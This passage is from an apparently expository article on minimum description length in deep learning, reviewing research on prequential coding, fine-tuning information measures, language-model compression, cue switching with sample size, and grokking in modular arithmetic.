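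Random labels provide a check on the method because an ordinary network can memorise them perfectly, which might look like learning. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational code as its objective, the final code was as long as a plain list of the labels, and the weights contained no information about them. With the true labels, about half of the total description length was information in the weights.

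### The same ranking at every sample size

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained many network designs on subsets of four image collections, from the full data down to a few examples per class. The largest collection was ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

With only about 2.3 photographs per class, a ResNet-101 (a much deeper relative of ResNet18) widened to 16 times the usual number of weights did no worse than the standard one. The width ResNet-101 needed to come close to its best performance was about the same for 10,000 photographs as for 1.2 million. On CIFAR-10, simpler networks needed between 1,024 and 2,048 nodes per hidden layer at every sample size. According to the crossover calculation, the best size should have grown with the data.

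Bornschein and colleagues also compared network designs that were large enough to fit their full training sets and did not improve noticeably when doubled in size. The designs that predicted best on the full data also tended to do best on small subsets, and no two designs had performance curves that crossed by more than the measurement uncertainty. With very few examples, every design did little better than guessing, and the gaps between designs were often widest at intermediate sample sizes. Bornschein and colleagues hypothesize that the ranking of sufficiently large networks never depends on sample size. They know of no theoretical argument for this, and the hypothesis does not cover small models such as logistic regression, which has no hidden layer.

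Their results depend on a correction called calibration. A large network trained on few examples soon becomes far too confident. Its error rate on new data levels off, but its loss keeps rising because it puts very low probabilities on the correct answers it misses. For example, a two-class network that is right 80% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 needs an average of 1.34 bits per label, more than the one bit that guessing takes. If it gave its choice a probability of 0.8, it would make the same choices but need only 0.72 bits.

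Bornschein and colleagues calibrated each network with one extra number, a temperature that divides all its scores before they become probabilities. They set aside 10% of the available examples to fit it. The loss then stayed stable during training, even for networks that were much too large by the usual standards.

Calibration also let them compute a prequential code length for one fixed network, with no switching. On MNIST, they compared logistic regression with a network of three hidden layers of 2,048 nodes each. These dimensions imply 7,850 weights for logistic regression and about ten million for the network. The network's code length was shorter by 11,982 nats (about 17,300 bits, or 0.29 bits per digit). A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, shortened it by another 4,800 bits.

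On ImageNet, the differences between the largest designs were less clear. ResNet-152 beat ResNet-101 by 37,000 nats, with an uncertainty of up to 20,000 nats for each comparison.

### What the receiver already has

In all these measurements, Bob starts with an untrained network. But Alice and Bob may agree on any code before she sees the outputs, so they can also agree to start from a network trained on other data, such as a language model pretrained on a large collection of text. The model's billions of weights then add nothing to the message, and Alice only has to send what is new in her examples.

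Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a network takes in during this kind of further training, or fine-tuning. The excess description length, or EDL, is

prequential code length of the n training outputs − n × (average loss of the final network on new data).

It is the number of bits that Alice sends beyond what the final network would need for n fresh examples.

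Take 50 examples with two equally common classes. Suppose that an untrained network learns nothing useful from so few, so the labels take 50 bits, its final loss is one bit per label and the EDL is zero. A pretrained network might need one bit for each of the first five labels, while it adapts to the task, and 0.3 bits for each of the others, for a total of 18.5 bits. The final network would need 15 bits for 50 new labels, so the EDL is 3.5 bits. The pretrained network would be much better under MDL, even if it has a billion weights and the untrained one has a thousand.

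EDL counts only information that helps the network predict new data, unlike the measure that Blier and Ollivier used, which subtracts the final network's loss on the training examples. If a network memorises 1,000 random two-class labels, Alice needs at least about 1,000 bits to send them. The final training loss is zero, so the weights contain about 1,000 bits by the older measure. But the network's loss on new random labels is still at least one bit each, so the EDL is at most about zero.

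Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data. Training far beyond the best stopping point can break this condition, and a negative EDL is then a sign that training has made those predictions worse. With unlimited data, the EDL approaches an earlier measure, surplus description length, which compares the learner with the best possible predictor.

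In small artificial models, one example can remove many bits of uncertainty. If a task follows one of 1,024 equally likely rules and each gives a different answer to the first question, encoding that answer takes ten bits, and the answer determines all the later ones. What a network learns about rare inputs adds little to the EDL, because the measure averages over new data. Learning the expected answer format can also produce a burst of savings at the start that is unrelated to ability.

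The paper is mainly about how to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. Bringing out an existing ability should take only a few bits, while teaching a new one requires the examples to supply all the missing information. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how many bits real models need to adapt to real tasks.

The starting network must also be independent of the examples. If its pretraining data contained the 50 labels, the network may predict them all perfectly, so that encoding them takes no bits. This amounts to choosing the code after seeing the outputs.

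### Sending the whole network

If the receiver doesn't already have the network, the message must include its weights. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used language models to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from 2006. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, reduced the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the compression program gzip. But at two bytes per weight, Chinchilla itself takes 140 gigabytes, so the complete message is 140 times as long as the original file.

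To see how the best network size depends on the amount of text, the researchers trained small networks on the first 100 million bytes and tested them on files of 10 million, 100 million and a billion bytes. For each file, the total fell and then rose as the networks grew, and the best size was larger for larger files.

The crossover formula gives approximate figures. The table uses the compression rates for the billion-byte file, on the assumption that they hold for files of every size.

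| Model | Size of the weights | Compressed text, as a share of the original | Text needed to overtake the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 weights | 0.4 MB | 30.9% | – |
| 800,000 weights | 1.6 MB | 21.7% | 13 MB |
| 3.2 million weights | 6.4 MB | 17.0% | 100 MB |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 2 GB | 11.3% | 35 GB |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14 GB | 8.9% | 500 GB |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 140 GB | 8.3% | 21,000 GB |

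The last step up in network size requires 42 times as much text as the one before it, because ten times as many weights improve compression by only 0.6 percentage points. Rounding in the published rates could change the amount of text required by several thousand gigabytes. The general pattern matches the MDL prediction that each amount of data has a definite best network size.

Two bytes per weight is probably more than the models need. Delétang and colleagues ran general-purpose compression programs on a network's 38 million weights and reduced their size by only 8% to 11%. But these programs look for repeated patterns and don't take into account how much each digit affects the predictions. Rounding experiments by Urdshals and colleagues (2025) suggest that the precision a model needs depends on its learning coefficient, which can be far below half the number of weights. If four bits per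 weight were enough, with no loss of accuracy, every crossover in the table would occur with a quarter as much text.

Alice and Bob could also avoid sending the weights by using the prequential code. Delétang and colleagues note that the message would then consist of the compressed text and the training program, and that other researchers had built very good compressors by training a network on the text as they compressed it. Alice and Bob must each do all the training, which took too much computation for the large models. On the same text, the same network could therefore add 140 gigabytes to the message or almost nothing, depending on whether Alice sent the weights or used the prequential code.

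### A code length that depends on training

The prequential code can give large networks short code lengths, but the length depends on the training procedure as well as the network. Blier and Ollivier trained the same 13-layer design in two ways on CIFAR-10. One procedure added altered copies of the photographs and rescaled the values passing between layers, and the other did neither. The code lengths differed considerably. Early stopping and calibration can also change the length without changing the number of weights. Ranking networks by prequential code length therefore ranks them together with their training procedures, and smaller networks do not necessarily come first.

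A short prequential code means that the network predicted well while it had few examples, so explaining a large network's success on small samples by its short description is nearly circular. The explanation is more informative when the code is fixed without looking at how well the network predicts, as in the random-directions calculation.

The same problem affects the most recent large measurement. In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying depth, batch size, weight decay strength and other settings. For each network they computed the regret, the prequential code length minus the final network's code length for the training labels. On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss. The correlation was 0.25 for an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data, the only other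 measure in the comparison based on the weights alone.

The regret can be computed without a separate test set, but its high correlation with the generalization gap is expected, because the two are defined similarly. The regret divided by n is the average loss on examples the network had not yet seen, minus the final training loss. The gap is the loss on unseen test examples minus the final training loss. They differ mainly in that the regret includes predictions from earlier stages, when the network had trained on less data. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the regret measures complexity.

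Yang and colleagues also turn the regret into a guarantee about test error, but it appears too loose to be useful. One term in their bound accounts for which examples went into the training set. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, that term alone comes to 0.54 nats per training example. A bound of only 0.18 nats would already allow a network that got every training label right and every test label wrong, so this bound can't rule out such a network.

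Another option is to fix a code for the weights in advance that doesn't depend on the training procedure. The variational code is one example, but someone has to choose the distribution for coding the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls this choice seemingly arbitrary and looks for codes that are close to optimal for any data. It proves that such codes exist, in an asymptotic sense, for Transformer encoders, a common type of network for processing text. Guarantees of this kind typically allow a fixed number of extra bits, which become negligible as the data grow but can matter a lot for small samples. The labels of 100 two-class examples take only 100 bits, so a difference of a few hundred bits between two equally reasonable codes is enough to change which network has the shortest description.

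## How trained networks move from simple to complex cues

So far, the sample size has determined which of several networks gives the shortest description. A researcher can also train one large network on different numbers of examples. The number of weights stays the same, but training finds different functions at different sample sizes, and some take more bits to describe than others. The question is whether ordinary training finds the function with the shortest total description at each sample size.

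The functions often differ in the cues they use. A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the label. Grass is a simple cue for cows, but it fails for a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is harder to learn but works on any background.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues apply the crossover formula to cues instead of networks. They predict that a network uses a simple cue when the training set is smaller than the crossover size and a more complex, more predictive cue when it is larger.

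### Three cues in one image

The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The images come from EMNIST, an enlarged version of MNIST with 280,000 digits. Marty and colleagues can flip some of the labels at random to make the digit's shape an imperfect cue.

Each image then goes into one of two environments. In the first, images labelled low are green and those labelled high are red. In the second, the colours are reversed. If 75% of the images are in the first environment, a network that uses only colour can be right 75% of the time. If the environments are equally common, colour alone gives no information about the label.

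The most complex cue is a watermark, a column of 32 random black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each environment has its own bank of patterns. A network that has memorised which patterns belong to which environment can tell which colour goes with which label, and so can work out the label exactly from the colour. This works even for flipped labels, because the colour follows the label and not the digit.

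The study covers two settings. The bits per label in the table follow from the share of labels each cue gets right, assuming the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Cue | Scenario A: share right | Scenario A: bits per label | Scenario B: share right | Scenario B: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 75% | 0.81 | 50% | 1 |
| Digit shape | 100% | 0 | 85% | 0.61 |
| Colour and watermark | no watermark | – | 100% | 0 |

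Digit shape is the robust cue, meaning it keeps working when conditions change. In scenario A, colour is simpler than shape but less reliable. In scenario B, the watermark is more complex than shape but more reliable, as long as the environments stay as they were in training.

The network had two hidden layers of 256 nodes and about 850,000 weights at every sample size. The researchers trained it from scratch on random subsets of the images, ten times for each subset size up to 500 and three times for each larger size.

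### How many bits a cue takes

To find the model cost of a cue, Marty and colleagues shuffled every other property among the images, so that only that cue still predicted the label. They then trained networks on growing amounts of these data. The model cost is the area between the learning curve and its final level, so it is low for a cue that networks learn from a few examples.

A network can also learn a cue partially. For example, it might distinguish round digits from straight ones long before it can read untidy handwriting. The researchers therefore treated each stage of learning as a separate candidate, with its own number of bits for describing the model and for encoding each label.

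Suppose, as an invented example, that a network learning digit shape needs 1 bit per new label for the first 100 examples, 0.6 bits for the next 300, 0.2 for the next 600 and 0.1 after that. The description length of the final network is the number of bits used above the final rate of 0.1 per label, which is 100 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.1 = 300 bits. After 400 examples, the network needs 0.2 bits per new label, and its description length is 100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4 = 200 bits. After 100 examples, it needs 0.6 bits per new label, and its description length is 100 × 0.4 = 40 bits.

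| Examples (n) | Trained on 100 | Trained on 400 | Trained on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | **160** | 240 | 320 |
| 600 | 400 | **320** | 360 |
| 2,000 | 1,240 | 600 | **500** |

The totals cross at exactly 400 and 1,000 examples, where the curve steps down. This happens with any falling curve. Among the stages of learning one cue, the stage with the shortest total for n examples is the one a network reaches after n examples. Its total equals the prequential code length of n labels. This assumes that the network has the same loss on the ordinary images as on the shuffled ones. The predicted switching size is therefore the sample size at which two cues have equally long prequential codes.

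An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), measured how many bits a small classifier needed to learn each of two cues, one wanted and one spurious, from the internal values of the language model GPT-2. It used a method that Lovering and colleagues published in 2021. Depending on the pair, the spurious cue took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the wanted one. These ratios don't include how many bits each cue saves per example, so they can't be used to calculate the training set size at which a network would switch cues.

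### Which cue a network uses

Marty and colleagues measured a network's reliance on a cue by shuffling that cue among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. In scenario A, shuffling the colours lowers the accuracy of a network that uses only colour from 75% to 50%, while shuffling the digits has no effect on it. Shuffling the digits lowers the accuracy of a network that uses only shape from 100% to 50%. They defined the observed switching size as the training-set size at which the drop for one cue overtakes the drop for the other.

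This definition puts the switch a little early in scenario A. If a network follows shape on a third of the images and colour on the rest, shuffling the digits lowers its accuracy by a third of 50 points, and shuffling the colours lowers it by two thirds of 25 points. These drops are equal, so the network counts as having switched although it still follows colour on most images.

The researchers also tested each network on images in which only one cue predicted the label. The test in which only digit shape predicted the label shows how well a network would do if the colours and watermarks changed.

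### From colour to shape and from shape to watermark

In scenario A, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and networks trained on more images relied on shape. The switch happened around the training set size that Marty and colleagues had predicted. More data therefore made the networks more robust. If the majority environment shrank to 25% of the images, a network that relied on colour would be right only 25% of the time, while one that relied on shape would still be right every time.

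In scenario B, reliance on shape was highest at intermediate sample sizes. With more images, the networks learned to use the watermarks instead of shape, which made them more accurate on images like those in the training set but less robust to new watermarks. A new watermark gives these networks no information about which colour scheme applies, so they are right about half the time, compared with 85% for a network that uses shape.

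Together, the two crossovers give the range of sample sizes in which MDL prefers the robust cue. With K for model cost and r for bits per label, as before, the range is

(K_shape − K_colour) / (r_colour − r_shape) < n < (K_watermark − K_shape) / (r_shape − r_watermark).

If the watermark takes few enough bits to describe, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and shape does not give the shortest description at any sample size. Even below the range, colour may not be the best choice, because storing the labels one by one can take fewer bits when there are very few examples.

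The researchers never tested both limits in one experiment, because scenario A has no watermark and colour alone is useless in scenario B. The full sequence from colour to shape to watermark is therefore inferred by combining results from the two scenarios.

Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can protect a network from learning complex, fragile cues. This is hard to apply because a researcher would need to know which cue is fragile to decide when to stop adding data, and could then usually remove that cue from the images instead. Pretraining makes this harder still, because it shortens the description length of complex cues and so moves both limits.

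### Predicted and observed switching sizes

Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, and compared the predicted switching size with the observed one each time. The correlation was 0.976, and the points lay close to the line where the two sizes are equal.

The effects went in the direction the crossover formula predicts. Networks switched from colour to shape earlier when colour was less reliable. Colour leaves 0.14 bits per label to encode when the minority environment contains 2% of the images and 0.72 when it contains 20%. If the model description lengths stayed the same, the switch would come five times earlier at 20%. Networks also switched from shape to watermark earlier when more labels were flipped. Shape leaves 0.08 bits per label with 1% of the labels flipped and 0.47 with 10%, so the range in which MDL favours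 shape would end nearly six times earlier.

The researchers varied the number of watermark patterns per environment from 1 to 100. According to the main text, more patterns delayed the switch to the watermark, but according to a figure caption, they made it happen earlier. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because adding patterns raises the model cost of the watermark without changing how many bits it saves, which can only raise the crossover size. The caption also ends with the same words as the adjacent caption for the noise experiments, where "earlier" is correct.

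A correlation of 0.976 is high, but it would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large. The closeness of the points to the line of equality is better evidence that the predictions are accurate. The correlation also pools both scenarios, so if one had much larger switching sizes than the other, it could be high even with poor predictions within each.

### What the agreement depends on

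The model costs come from training the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict, so the result means that how quickly a network learns each cue alone predicts which cue it will use when several are available. This is useful to know because cues might have interfered with each other during training, but it is a weaker finding than that networks choose the shortest description in any absolute sense.

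The networks used shape before the watermark, whereas an ideal code would use the watermark early and might never use shape. With 50 patterns per environment, there are 100 patterns in all. Bob already has the images, so Alice can tell him the environment of each pattern with 100 bits. She also needs to state the rule that combines pattern and colour, which might take a few hundred bits more. Bob can then work out every label exactly, and after several hundred examples the message is shorter than a plain list of labels. A rule for reading handwriting would almost certainly take more bits. The watermark is complex because this network needs many examples to find it.

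In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) criticise this way of estimating a network's description length by subtraction, because no receiver could rebuild the network from a message of that length. They propose a code that lets the receiver rebuild it. A student network generates possible training samples from a random seed shared with the receiver, and a stronger teacher network picks one. The message records only the choice, so it is very short when the student agrees with the teacher. For networks with 100 million weights, trained on text or images, this code was much shorter than the subtraction estimate.

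If the same is true of the digit networks, the estimated model description lengths for the cues are too long, and a prediction based on the shorter code would put the switch at a much smaller sample size. The predictions from the longer estimates were still about right, which suggests that the switching size depends on the speed of learning rather than the length of the best available code. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. A wider digit network might therefore switch at a different sample size, but Marty and colleagues tried only one size of network.

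The bound on description length that Yang and colleagues proved doesn't help much here, because it covers only networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and a colour network in scenario A gets a quarter of its labels wrong. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, three networks that fitted very badly had a negative area, which can't be the length of a description. The area also depends on the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues, who define almost the same quantity, advise comparing two areas using the same order for both or averaging over several orders.

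Ordinary training does not minimise the total description length, so some other rule might explain the switch equally well. In the invented example, suppose that the colour model takes 5 bits to describe and leaves 0.81 bits to encode per label. A network that has learned shape from 100 examples already predicts better, at 0.6 bits per label, so a learner that used whichever cue predicted best would switch at 100 examples. A learner that minimised the total description length would switch only at about 167, where the total for colour, 5 + 0.81n, equals the total for shape, 40 + 0.6n. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, with cues in place of Markov models. Marty and colleagues did not compare their predictions with the simpler rule of using the cue that predicts best.

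The training procedure might also produce part of the effect. Training stopped after three passes through the data without a noticeable improvement. Each update used 64 images, so a pass takes 8 updates with 500 images and 782 with 50,000. Networks trained on little data could therefore stop after far fewer updates, while they still rely on whatever they learned first. The same procedure produced the model costs, so the predictions would include some of this effect and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

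### Gradual switches

Each candidate in the calculation uses only one kind of cue, so the calculation predicts a sudden switch. The trained networks changed gradually, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of cues may be best near the switch.

A mixture of cues can give a shorter description than one cue alone. If a network in scenario A has learned to read shape well enough to be right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the colour, encoding each label from shape alone takes 0.61 bits. Using colour as well reduces this to 0.51 bits, because the network can be more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they disagree. If adding colour takes 20 bits, it shortens the total description once there are more than about 200 examples. Under MDL, the network should therefore keep using colour until it can read shape nearly perfectly. Real tasks usually have many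 partly reliable cues, so mixtures are the normal case and a single training-set size for switching cues is harder to define.

### Tests on other data

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also found that more data helped in an experiment with coloured digits. Networks with ordinary training classified 69% of images correctly under changed conditions after 500 examples and 90% after 2,000. Networks trained on grey images, which have no colour to mislead them, reached 82% and 93%, so the gap due to colour shrank from 13 points to 3. Two sample sizes are too few to locate the switch or test a prediction of its size, but the shrinking gap is consistent with scenario A.

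Under the crossover formula, more data should never favour a complex cue over an equally reliable simple one, because the complex cue saves no bits per example. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues with two equally reliable cues. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The networks used only the digit, and even large changes to the photograph did not affect their answers. The result was the same with larger networks, regularisation and combinations of several networks.

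A harder case for the theory arises when a simple cue interferes with learning a better, complex one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input is useful alone, like colour and watermark in scenario B. A third input is a simple but unreliable cue. They proved that the network learns the simple cue first and that this slows down learning of the correct rule. When the simple cue was as strong as possible, it still dominated at the sample size that would have been enough to learn the rule without it.

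Marty and colleagues measured the model description length for each cue with the other cues shuffled, so their estimates leave out this interference, which would make real switches later than predicted. The formula also predicts a late switch when the simple cue is very strong, because the correct rule then saves few bits per example. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the formula outright. For a weaker simple cue, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but does not forget the simple cue, which looks more like a mixture than a switch.

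*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on images with fine texture learned from a few coarse patterns, even though many fine ones together predicted the label better. The networks used either a few coarse patterns or many fine ones, and never a small number of fine ones. MDL allows the preference for coarse patterns if the sample is below the crossover size, because a model that uses many fine patterns takes more bits to describe. But a network that got stuck on the coarse patterns during training would look the same, and only an experiment with different sample sizes could distinguish the two explanations.

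Other work suggests that training settings can change which cue a network uses even when n stays the same. Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used images with a bright digit and a dim one, and found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied more on the reliable cue and were more compressible. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves, assuming that a network contains separate parts for separate cues, that training on all the examples at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the correct cue. In the digit experiments, any sample of 64 images or fewer fitted into a single batch, which could be another reason why networks trained on the smallest samples relied on colour.

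Gong and Fu, in *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias*, found that balancing the different kinds of training example was more effective at reducing reliance on simple cues than enlarging the training set. The crossover formula suggests why. In scenario A, if the models' description lengths stayed the same, raising the minority environment from 2% to 20% of the images would have the same effect as having five times as many images. At 50%, colour no longer predicts the label, so using it does not help a network at any sample size.

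## When memorising the examples is the shorter description

Small samples favour simple rules over complex ones, but with very few examples the shortest description may contain no rule at all. A memorising solution stores the answer to each training example separately, so its description gets longer with every example, while the description of a general rule stays the same length. Below some sample size, the stored answers therefore take fewer bits than the rule.

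### The sample size at which a rule becomes shorter than a list

If each answer takes h bits to state, a list of n answers takes n·h bits. Suppose that a rule takes K bits and gets every answer right. The list and the rule take equally many bits when

n = K / h.

If the rule is sometimes wrong and leaves r bits per example, it breaks even with the list at K/(h − r) examples. This is the crossover formula with a list in place of the simpler network. Storing the list in a network's weights does not shorten the total description. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, a lookup table removes all the bits needed to describe the data given the model, but adds exactly as many to the description of the model.

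In addition modulo 113, sums of 113 or more wrap around to zero, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Storing one of the 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits. Suppose a network's version of the rule takes 2,000 bits, an invented figure. The last column assumes that 10% of the answers are wrong, so correcting the rule's predictions takes 1.15 bits per example.

| Examples (n) | List of answers | Rule, clean answers | Rule, 10% wrong answers |
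|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **682** | 2,000 | 2,115 |
| 300 | 2,046 | **2,000** | 2,345 |
| 1,000 | 6,820 | **2,000** | 3,150 |
| 10,000 | 68,202 | **2,000** | 13,497 |

The rule becomes shorter than the list at 293 examples with clean answers and at 353 with noisy ones. With 100 examples, the shortest description is a list, which does not help predict the answers to the other 12,669 possible additions.

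The number of examples at which the rule becomes a shorter description than memorising depends as much on the code as on the data. In a programming language, an instruction to add two numbers and take the remainder might need only 100 bits, and the rule would then be shorter with 15 or more examples. Memorising also matters less when a short rule is partly right, as colour was in the digit experiments of Marty and colleagues. Modular addition has no obvious rule that is partly right, so it is a good task in which to look for a switch from memorising to generalising.

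### A network that memorises first and generalises later

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2021 that small networks trained on such arithmetic sometimes get every training answer right while failing on new ones, then start getting the new ones right after much more training. They called this grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay in generalisation to competition between two solutions inside one network. They trained a small one-layer transformer on part of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. In one randomly chosen run, the network answered every training example correctly by step 200. Its loss on new additions began to fall only at about step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000.

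Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the general solution in these networks turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the total. It works for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

Even after a network gets every training answer right, the loss still falls if the network becomes more confident. Greater confidence usually takes larger weights, while weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Varma and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reaches a given level of confidence with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the general solution is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. The network memorises first because the general solution takes longer to learn.

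They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed answer tables, and training could adjust the strength of each. The general table was right on all inputs, and the other was right only on the training inputs. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient than the other table, the loss on new inputs never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the loss on new inputs fell immediately.

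### The critical data-set size

Efficiency depends on the amount of data in much the same way as description length does. A solution that already predicts a new training example correctly can stay as it is. A memorising solution has to change for nearly every new example, and each change adds some weight norm. Varma and colleagues inferred that as the training set grows, the general solution's efficiency stays constant and the memorising solution's efficiency falls. At some critical data-set size the two are equal, and below that size memorising is the more efficient way to fit the examples.

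To test this, they needed networks that contained only one of the solutions. They trained one group on random answers, which can only be memorised. They trained another on large data sets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the angle calculation. At a fixed level of confidence, the weight norm rose with the number of examples in the first group and stayed flat in the second. In both groups the weight norm varied a good deal between random starting points, so the critical size varies too.

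More surprisingly, the theory predicted that a network that has already learned the general solution should go back to memorising if it continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, but here the researchers only remove examples. They trained networks on all the additions, then continued on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, accuracy on the removed additions dropped sharply from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed perfect. The same happened on many of the nine other arithmetic and algebraic tasks they tried.

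They also predicted that stronger weight decay would not move the threshold, because it penalises both solutions in the same proportion. The curves for different strengths almost coincided on modular addition and on most of the other tasks.

Multiplying the model cost by a weight w leaves the crossover at K/h, as long as both solutions fit every training example. The totals become w·K for the rule and w·n·h for the memorised answers, so w cancels. The heavier weights that Zhu and Srebro studied did postpone the crossover between two networks, but only because those networks also differed in data cost. If Alice sends the answers as plain data without a network, w applies only to the rule and the crossover moves.

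In theory, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples could end up with a mixture of both solutions, though it need not. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

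### One threshold or several

The critical size also depends on where training starts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% accuracy on unseen addition problems. Networks that started from the general solution were still that accurate after further training on only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

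MDL gives a single crossover for a given code, rather than two thresholds. Varma and colleagues found that networks starting from the general solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on the same number of examples. Between the two thresholds, a network trained from scratch can therefore settle on memorising even though the general solution has a lower training loss.

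Weight decay also can't be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient solutions to some extent, but they didn't test this.

### Weight norm is not a number of bits

Varma and colleagues measured weight norm, so their critical size is the number of training examples at which memorising and generalising need the same norm. Under Hinton and van Camp's bell-curve code, the description length of the weights includes a multiple of their squared norm, but it also depends on how precisely Alice has to state them, which the norm doesn't measure. A network with small weights can still store a lot of information in their later digits.

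DeMoss and colleagues approximated each network's description length in bits. They simplified and rounded each network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. On arithmetic modulo 113, the compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Networks trained without any measures against overfitting stayed large and never generalised.

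The measurement depends on good compression. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, without simplifying them first, the measured complexity of networks trained with weight decay alone didn't clearly rise and fall on addition and subtraction. They also used one training-set size for each task, such as 20% of all pairs for addition. The experiment therefore shows that the general solution takes fewer bits at that size, but it doesn't locate the crossover.

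The networks' compressed sizes were too large to guarantee anything about accuracy on new data. With 2,554 training additions, the bound used in the paper is informative only if a network's complexity is below about 5,100, and none of the networks was that simple. A list of the same answers takes about 17,400 bits, so a network can be well above 5,100 and still be shorter than the list.

### Larger networks need fewer examples

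Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the addition experiment with networks of different widths. Networks with a width of 32 needed about 4,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly, while networks twice as wide needed about 3,000. Larger networks could also memorise more random answers.

The list of answers is equally long whatever the width of the network, so K/h gives a lower threshold only if the rule takes fewer bits in a wider network. Counting weights doesn't explain the lower threshold, because both solutions occupy the same network and so have the same number of weights. The falling threshold makes more sense if K and h are measured within a particular network. A wider network may be able to do the angle calculation with a smaller weight norm. It may also be easier to train, so that it finds a good general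 solution more often, as Lawrence and colleagues suggested for their oversized networks. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the norm of each solution at each width, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Huang and colleagues combined the two trends to explain double descent. A very small network can't memorise all its examples, and it sometimes learns part of the general rule because that is the only way to lower its loss further. A somewhat larger network memorises everything. A still larger one generalises because its critical size is below the number of examples. With 2,600 training additions, networks with widths from 24 to 40 got almost no new additions right, while some smaller and larger networks did better. This dip in accuracy disappeared with 4,000 or 5,000 examples. At 3,000 examples, the dip was deeper on a harder task, the square of the sum modulo 113,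 as they had predicted.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with description lengths. They trained networks on 3,000 additions together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions whose answers were random. Under MDL, the subtractions should not affect how a network handles addition, because their answers have to be listed either way and the rule for addition still saves the same number of bits. But networks generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than networks that needed to learn only addition. Giving the two tasks separate weights lowered the required size, which suggests that the tasks competed for the same weights during training. Adding up separate description lengths does not account for this competition.

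### More tasks or more training on the same tasks

In all these experiments, more data favoured the general rule, but in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied transformers for which more training data could favour either solution. In one experiment, each task was an urn of balls of several types in fixed proportions. They made up D urns before training. For every training sequence they picked one urn at random and drew balls from it, and the network had to predict each ball from the earlier ones. Adapting to a sequence in this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

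A network can predict the next ball in two ways. The memorising predictor stores the proportions of all D training urns, works out which of them probably produced the sequence, and predicts accordingly. The general predictor counts the balls seen so far, adding one imaginary ball of each type, as Laplace's rule does for coins. It works equally well for urns outside the training set. The memorising predictor makes better predictions on the training urns, especially early in a sequence, but its description has to include all their proportions.

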